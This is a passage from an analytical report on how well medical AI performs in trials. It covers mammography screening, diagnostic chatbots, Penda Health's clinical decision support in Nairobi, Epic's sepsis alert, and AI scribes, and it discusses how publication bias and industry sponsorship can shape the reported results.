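Finding a cancer several years early can save a life, so this does not mean that most of the 76 were overdiagnosed. Counting both kinds, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers to begin with. If AI only found cancers earlier, the comparison group should catch up over the next rounds of screening, provided both groups get the same kind of screening from then on. A gap that never closed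 would be a sign of overdiagnosis.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. About 30% of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these never would. But the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 compared with 48) or of a more aggressive subtype (43 compared with 59), though chance could explain either difference.

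*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but cancers found early and cancers that would never have grown are both likely to be small.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this rise comes from the extra detections, so it is not independent evidence of benefit. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%, even if every extra cancer detected was harmless.

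A larger trial could measure the effect on interval cancers more precisely, but detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 with 80% power would take about 600,000 women in each group, more than eleven times as many as in MASAI. Deaths are rarer and take longer to occur, which is why researchers rely on surrogates.

A health service may not need to know how AI affects deaths before adopting it for mammography. If AI is no worse for patients and removes 44% of the readings, it is useful wherever radiologists are scarce, and MASAI supports that case well. AI does not reduce the doctor's work in colonoscopy, because the doctor still does the whole examination and takes about half a minute longer with AI. The argument for AI there depends much more on whether finding the extra polyps benefits patients.

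### How often trials of medical AI succeed

Trials of AI in screening are part of a wider clinical literature in which most results are favourable. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published from 2018 to late 2023. The main result was favourable in 70 of them (81%). Of these, 65 found a significant improvement and five showed that AI was no worse than the alternative.

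The trials were mostly small, with a median of 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 took place at a single centre, so the results may depend on one hospital's staff, patients and equipment. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 trials, and four groups ran 24 of those: Wuhan University and the companies Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm. More than half of all the trials had a main outcome related to diagnosis, such as the share of polyps found.

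A newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar share of positive trials. It covered literature up to January 2026 and classified 40 of 54 trials (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Han and colleagues' figure was 76%, counting only significant improvements. The two reviews used different criteria, so the difference between these figures doesn't show a trend. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 trials, also found significant effects in more than two-thirds, mostly on intermediate measures of care, but judged only a quarter of the trials to be at low risk of bias.

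For comparison, *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size calculations* followed up trials of all kinds from their original protocols. Of the 50 trials with usable results, 25 were positive.

Publication bias could explain the whole difference between 50% and 76%. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) found that only 27 of 74 registered randomised trials involving AI (36%) had disclosed results within three years of finishing. Suppose researchers complete 100 trials and publish 36, of which 27 succeeded. The true success rate is 27% if every unpublished trial failed, and 75% if the unpublished trials did as well as the published ones. For the true rate to be 50%, successful trials would have to be about three times as likely to be published as unsuccessful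 ones (27 of 50 versus 9 of 50).

That is possible, but these figures can't confirm it or rule it out. Maru and colleagues searched for papers by their trial registration numbers, so they will have missed some, and other results may have come out after three years. Publication bias is a poor explanation for MASAI, since a registered trial of more than 100,000 women in a national screening programme would be hard to abandon quietly. It is a greater concern for the many small trials, and Bretthauer and colleagues give it as one reason they have little confidence in the pooled gain in adenoma detection.

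Sponsorship may account for some of the difference. Companies developed 47 of the 86 systems in Han and colleagues' review. In the comparison group of 50 trials, 10 of the 15 run by industry were positive, compared with 15 of the 35 that researchers initiated. With so few industry trials, the difference between their 67% and the 76% for medical AI is not statistically significant.

The choice of outcome probably matters as well. A system built to highlight polyps is likely to increase the number found, and a trial of a few hundred patients may be enough to show it. In Han and colleagues' data, though, trials with diagnostic outcomes found a significant improvement no more often than the rest (34 of 46, compared with 31 of 40). Many of the other outcomes were also close to what the AI directly controls, such as how long patients' blood sugar stayed within a target range. Large trials that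 measure disease itself can succeed far less often, as the registered heart-disease trials in Kaplan and Irvin's review did.

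## Doctors and patients using chatbots: gains in some trials and none in others

Screening AI receives a complete image and marks what it finds. A medical chatbot depends much more on its users, who decide what to tell it and which suggestions to accept. Chatbots greatly improved doctors' answers in some trials and made little difference in others. Members of the public who used a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do about their symptoms than those without one, and were worse at working out the cause. When researchers also tested the chatbot alone, it usually scored higher than the people using it.

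### Trials with written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, and everyone could use their normal resources, such as Google. Nobody received training in using the chatbot. For each case, doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The markers did not know who had used GPT-4.

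The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8), so a large gain is unlikely. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92%. That was an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, but the interval is wide (2 to 30) because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on each of the six cases.

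The same group also tested treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 American doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, and took about two minutes longer per case.

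The two trials are weak evidence that GPT-4 helps doctors more with choosing treatments than with making diagnoses. Their estimates differ by 4.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.6. If the true effects were equal, chance would still produce a gap this large in about one in five pairs of trials.

A trial in Pakistan found a much larger gain. All 58 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had first completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, according to LUMS, the university which led the trial. The researchers then gave half of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o. Those doctors averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it.

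In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) redesigned the chatbot instead. They tested 70 American doctors on the same cases Goh and colleagues had used, with the same scoring. Their customised GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out disagreements. A researcher also showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case.

Some doctors used this system from the start and averaged 85%. Others, chosen at random, first answered on their own and averaged 75%. Their average rose to 82% when they revised their answers after consulting the system, although some of that rise may have come from looking at the case again. Comparing the 85% with the 75% avoids this problem, but doctors who knew they would soon see the AI's opinion may have put less effort into their first answers.

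In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, such as a sudden, very severe headache. They named possible causes and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

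Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and using a chatbot made no significant difference. Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, and participants without a chatbot had 76% higher odds of naming one. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%.

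| Trial | People | Task | Comparison | Difference with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 US doctors, untrained | Diagnosis | Usual resources | +2 points (−4 to 8) |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 92 US doctors | Treatment decisions | Usual resources | +6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 58 doctors in Pakistan, 20 hours' training | Diagnosis | Usual resources, same training | +27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
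| Everett and colleagues | 70 US doctors, short demonstration | Diagnosis | First answers of doctors who had not yet seen the AI's | +10 points (5 to 15) |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 UK adults | Choosing what to do about symptoms | Usual resources | No significant difference |

### How much of the AI's lead reaches its users

The doctors in Pakistan had more to gain from AI, because they scored only 43% without it, compared with 74% for the American doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial. We can allow for this by comparing the gain among doctors who used AI with the AI's own lead over unaided doctors. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided doctors, and doctors who used it gained 2 points, or about an eighth of that lead. In Pakistan, doctors who used GPT-4o gained 27.5 points, and GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher still, so the doctors gained about 70%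 of its 39-point lead.

If the American doctors had also closed 70% of their 16-point gap with GPT-4, their scores would have risen by 11 points, which is above the top of the trial's confidence interval. So the lower starting point in Pakistan probably explains only part of the difference between the trials. This comparison is rough because the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The AI's score when working "alone" also depends on people. Doctors had already examined the patients and chosen which findings to include in the written case, and in Goh and colleagues' trial the researchers had refined the prompt. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify letting AI diagnose patients without a doctor. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes other research in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information. In one review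 of more than 500 studies, only 5% had tested medical AI on real patient data.

### Why people do worse than the AI they use

People may give a chatbot too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their participants' conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

People may also ignore correct advice or fail to recognise it. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of conversations with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers. So roughly half of the drop came from GPT-4o naming relevant conditions less often in conversation, and the rest from participants leaving them out of their answers.

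The chatbots often made it hard for participants to choose the right condition. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

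It is less clear why the American doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

Finally, people may accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others, with an interval from 8 to 20.

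If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Training therefore did not prevent doctors from following bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

### How a better model can fail to help

Suppose that doctors working alone diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly. An AI gets 80 right, including 20 that the doctors get wrong, but it is wrong about 10 that they get right. When it disagrees with them, they adopt its answer half of the time. The number they get right with AI is

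*70 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 75*

The hospital then switches to a model that gets 90 cases right. It is right about 26 that the doctors get wrong, and wrong about only 6 that they get right. But it interrupts them more often, so they start dismissing its alerts and adopt its answer only a quarter of the time:

*70 + 0.25 × 26 − 0.25 × 6 = 75*

The AI has become 10 points more accurate, but the doctors using it have not improved. If they had kept adopting its answer half the time, they would have got 80 cases right.

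Always deferring to the new model would raise the total to 90. Doctors who accepted all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes would get 70 + 26 = 96 right. Doctors in the Pakistani trial outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, which LUMS says involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

### AI in Nairobi's clinics

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, most visits are with a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, GPT-4o automatically checks it. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can choose to read. A red warning marks a serious concern, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

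Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool, called AI Consult, prompted one officer to refer an infant with a heart murmur whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. In early 2025, Penda and OpenAI gave the tool to about half of the clinical officers, chosen at random, at 15 clinics to measure how much it helps across thousands of ordinary visits.

For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), doctors reviewed the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with AI had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it.

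These gains came after a slow start. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower with AI, and the confidence interval included zero. Officers often didn't correct the problems that triggered red warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each officer how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them, it stayed at about 40%.

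The same model therefore seems to have become more useful once people acted on its advice. But Penda made several changes at once and had no group that used the tool without coaching. The difference between the effects on treatment errors in the first month and later could also be due to chance, which would produce a gap this large about one time in 14.

The reviewers also judged visits only from written records, so if the tool prompts an officer to write fuller notes, the care may look better than it was. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

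Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up.

### A later trial of patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more thoroughly. Their trial at Penda ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

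Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread very differently across the clinics; one clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group.

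Officers' decisions did seem to improve. Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. But the groups did not clearly differ on more specific measures, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the better decisions in its headline, but a headline saying that the trial found no significant effect on patients' health would have been just as accurate.

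Officers still rejected much good advice. The reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

Even if AI did help patients, this trial was probably too small to show it. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Suppose instead that failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors in the earlier study, from 2% to about 1.75%. For an outcome that occurs with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the number of patients needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

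*16 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 50,000*

That is more than ten times as many as the trial had, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, which raises the number further. A 14-day follow-up may also miss important benefits. For example, if the officer had sent the infant with the heart defect home, the mistake might not have become apparent within two weeks.

The two Penda studies therefore don't conflict. Both found better decisions in the written records, but neither could establish or rule out a modest benefit to patients.

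### Which differences explain the results

The choice of outcome clearly matters. This explanation has the most direct support, because Agweyu and colleagues found that officers' decisions were rated better but treatment failures among their patients did not fall significantly. It can't explain why the trials with written cases disagree about diagnosis, though, since those trials scored doctors on similar things.

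Training is a plausible explanation for the large gain in Pakistan, but that trial did not test it because both groups had the same 20 hours of training. The trial measured the effect of giving GPT-4o to trained doctors. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points and the others lost an estimated half a point, but the intervals overlap almost completely. To test the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly choose who receives it and then give everyone the same chatbot.

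The evidence for the interface is somewhat better. Everett and colleagues found a gain of 10 points on the same cases for which Goh and colleagues found a gain of 2. Chance would produce a difference this large between the trials only about one time in 20. But the trials took place a year apart, with different doctors and probably different versions of GPT-4, and no group in the later trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Everett and colleagues did randomise whether doctors saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own, and found no significant difference in overall scores.

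I think training and the interface probably matter, because each can make people more likely to give the AI the full case and consider its answer properly. The type of case may matter too, but the difference between Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial and their treatment trial is too small to show it.

Bean and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of model mattered, by assigning each person to one of three models. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in 49% to 65% of cases. People using any of the three were about as accurate as people without a chatbot. Among these models, at least, those that scored higher on their own did not lead users to better decisions.

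All of these trials tested models first released in 2023 or 2024, and newer ones give much better advice. Epocrates reports that a newer model scored a median of 89% on treatment cases by itself, compared with 41% for doctors using GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without AI. Doctors could therefore gain much more from using the newer model, but the study did not test how much they would. Adam Rodman, one of its authors, told Narang (2026) that the models' accuracy does not mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

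## Vendors' figures and independent evaluations of hospital software

Hospitals often buy AI as part of a larger software package, and the seller usually supplies the first figures on how well the AI works. Independent evaluators sometimes get much worse results. The best-known example is a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems. At the time, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software.

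### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic's model calculates a risk score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score is high.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays.

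Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays. The model sent an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. So for every 1,000 stays, it flagged about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, missed the other 47, and raised roughly 170 false alarms.

Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, while Michigan used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or tests. Michigan excluded scores that came after a doctor had acted, because an alert is of little use by then.

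Late scores can make a model look much better. Suppose it ranks patients correctly 63% of the time before doctors suspect sepsis and 95% of the time once they have ordered antibiotics, which the first version counted as a warning sign. If 40% of the sepsis cases in a test have late scores, the overall AUC is

*0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76*

That matches the bottom of Epic's range, although the model is no better at giving early warnings. The 95% and 40% are invented.

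Differences between hospitals' patients also mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). Almost none of the variation between their results was due to chance. AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures came from three sites and fell near the top of that range.

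Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. But Michigan's test came closer to measuring whether the alert identifies patients whose sepsis doctors have not yet recognised, which is what a hospital needs to know.

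Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and could be adjusted to each hospital's data. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same places. Singh and a co-author, who had found Epic's earlier figures too high in the 2021 study, also worked on this one and found the new figures about right.

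A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model had its highest AUC, 0.92, at a health system where its alerts were not the most reliable, because fewer than 2% of patients there had sepsis.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, which means the alert caught only about 42% (0.6 × 0.7) of all cases there.

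All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so its accuracy without that adjustment remains unknown. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first.

### Time saved by AI note-taking

AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the notes. Estimates of how much time they save vary widely. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that doctors and other primary care providers spent 69% less time on documentation in simulated visits, although the visits were not significantly shorter. Bruce (2026) reports that AI scribes cut the time taken to close patients' charts by up to 39% at Jefferson Health, an American health system. Randomised trials have found smaller savings.

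*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product, Nabla, or their usual way of working. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without a scribe. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, which was not a significant difference.

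The averages include many visits without AI, because doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, the saving in those visits was about 32% (9.5% ÷ 0.295), with an interval from 6% to 58%.

The University of Wisconsin tested a third product, Abridge, on 66 doctors and other practitioners over 24 weeks. All of them eventually received it, but the researchers randomly chose who started first. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) reports that practitioners spent 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, less on notes with the product. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* specifies that this was per day.

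Participants also seemed to do less work outside working hours. But Afshar and Baumann (2026), who helped run the trial, explain in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that this result depended on a few extreme values. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the saving was 0.19 hours, with an interval from 0 to 0.38, and was no longer significant. The saving in time spent on notes held up in a similar check.

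| Study | Product | Use | Time | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | Nabla | 29.5% of visits | 9.5% less on notes (1.8% to 17.2% less) | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| UCLA trial | DAX | 33.5% of visits | 1.7% less on notes (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Wisconsin trial | Abridge | 71% of notes (median) | 22 minutes a day less on notes (10 to 33 less) | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |

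Differences in use may explain much of the variation in time saved. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 doctors in which each 10-percentage-point increase in scribe use was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation time per scheduled hour. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 12 minutes less for a doctor who uses the scribe in 30% of visits and 28 minutes less for one who uses it in 71%. The data are observational, though, and doctors may use a scribe more because it suits their work.

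A larger observational study found savings in the same range. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes how the study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 non-users. Users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system per eight hours of scheduled appointments (interval 9.1 to 17.7), according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. TechTarget reports that those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 21.3 minutes.

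*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Duke University that randomised the order in which 160 volunteers used two scribes. In the trial, one product saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other (interval 1.5 to 4.9). Nobody was randomly assigned to work without a scribe, so the trial is much better evidence about which product to buy than about whether to buy one.

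### Burnout and errors

AI scribes seem to reduce exhaustion more reliably than they save time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the study that attracted the most attention, surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Yale Daily News' *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (2025) notes that Abridge made the scribe, and HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* reports that several of the study's authors disclosed ties to the company.

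The study had no comparison group. Clinicians may have volunteered when they were unusually exhausted and then recovered for other reasons. The study also enrolled 451 people, but the published result covers only 263 of them. If burnout did not change among the other 188, it fell by about 7.6 percentage points across everyone enrolled (13.1 × 263 ÷ 451), instead of 13.1.

The published odds ratio, which JUCM gives as 0.26 (interval 0.13 to 0.54), can also mislead. It sounds like a fall of three-quarters, but the raw percentages imply an odds ratio of about 0.59. The lower figure comes from a statistical model that estimates changes in individual clinicians' odds, which are often larger than the change in the whole group's odds.

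The Wisconsin trial suggests that at least some of the benefit is real. It had a comparison group and no funding from Abridge, and it found a clear reduction in exhaustion. Professional fulfilment also rose slightly, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.004 to 0.28). That interval excludes zero, but the trial had two main outcomes and used a stricter threshold for each, so the researchers did not count the rise as significant.

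At UCLA, doctors with DAX reported less exhaustion even though they saved little or no time. Listening to a patient without typing may be less tiring, or doctors may have given more positive answers because they knew they had a new tool. Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) found evidence of lower burnout only among voluntary early adopters. Across three studies, exhaustion fell by 0.35 points on average, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33.

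Doctors' impressions of their own time savings were as unreliable as those of the developers in METR's study. In the study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely to have saved time than the doctors who didn't think so.

Scribes also make mistakes. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They also reported one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, 7,966 reviewed notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. These figures don't show how many notes contained a dangerous error, because an average can be high even if a few notes are very bad. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports longer notes, another possible drawback.

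### How a funder can influence a result without false data

A company that pays for a study can influence it before anyone analyses the data. Healthed's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* lists the study's design, the framing of its questions and selective reporting as common ways sponsors influence studies. Epic's original test shows how much the question matters. Predicting which patients doctors will treat for sepsis is easier than warning doctors about patients they have missed, and a buyer who sees only an AUC can't tell which one the company tested.

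The measured saving also depends on what the AI is compared with. The simulation that found a 69% saving compared AI with writing notes by hand. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85% of the participants already used templates and 59% used speech-recognition software, so an AI scribe had less time left to save. A company could truthfully advertise the 69% figure to hospitals whose doctors have long used such tools.

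Reporting the best subgroup inflates results even when the tool works equally well for everyone. Suppose a scribe saves exactly 10% of documentation time in each of eight departments, and each department's estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The highest of the eight estimates will average about

*10 + 1.42 × 10 ≈ 24%*

where 1.42 is the average maximum of eight random draws from a standard bell curve. The company can then advertise savings of "up to 24%". Bruce's article on Jefferson Health reports savings of up to 39% in the time taken to complete patients' records and up to 16.6% in after-hours work. Those figures may be accurate for some groups of staff, but they are not averages for everyone. Reporting results only for people who used a product as recommended, as makers of educational software have done, has a similar effect.

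The choice of outcome can change a result's direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a study of 99 clinicians using DAX, in which documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient but after-hours time in the records system rose significantly. A company could publish the first finding and leave out the second.

A short study also favours the seller if enthusiasm fades or problems take time to appear. Abridge's 30-day result cannot show whether burnout returns after a year. Longer trials cost more and give competitors time to release better products, so a company may prefer a short one without meaning to mislead.

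Finally, a company decides which results to publicise. When Nabla (2025) announced the UCLA trial, it reported the 9.5% saving and pointed out that DAX had no significant effect, but left out the confidence intervals, the low rate of use and the inaccuracies. It also said that the trial had analysed more than 48,000 visits, but doctors used either scribe in only about 15,000 of them.

The trial also doesn't firmly establish that Nabla is better than DAX. Their savings differ by 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.9, so a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20 if the products were equally good. UCLA, which had paid for much of the research, was more cautious. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* warns that the results of a short study at one centre may not apply elsewhere.

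Buyers also have a stake in the results. Wisconsin's health system expanded its use of Abridge after the trial and reports saving $4.4 million by cutting its use of remote human scribes. With that much money involved, it had good reason to run an honest trial before buying, but it may also want to defend the purchase afterwards.

### Evidence on industry sponsorship

The best data on sponsorship come from studies of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

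This difference could arise without bias, because companies may choose to test products that are already likely to succeed, or run trials large enough to detect a real benefit. But conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Better products would not explain that, which suggests some authors presented their results too favourably.

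Standard quality checks did not reveal the problem. Sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, describes "subtle but systematic biases" in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) and wants reviewers to take funding into account.

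Cochrane's search ended in 2015, and its figures can't be applied directly to AI. No well-established equivalent exists for AI studies, so the effect of sponsorship on their results is unknown. The effect could be larger than for drugs, because many AI products reach users without the trials that regulators require for new drugs. It could be smaller, because a hospital can test software it already owns without the company's help, as Michigan did.

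### What companies can add

Excluding company research would also discard useful evidence. Companies have records of how people use their products, can switch features on for randomly chosen users, and can pay for trials that universities could not afford. Some publish unwelcome results. Anthropic, for example, reported that its coding agent did not clearly increase the number of papers social scientists produced, and that developers learned less when they used AI assistance. Independent testing also supported Epic's figures for its second sepsis model.

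Asking what the company controlled is therefore more useful than asking only whether it paid. Google, for example, left the maths test in Sierra Leone to an outside consultancy, and Jellyfish had little say over Chen and Stratton's manuscript. Wisconsin bought Abridge under an ordinary contract and used its own data to measure the results. Abridge could still update the software during the trial without notice, so the researchers checked every two weeks for sudden changes in how people used it.

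### Access to usage data

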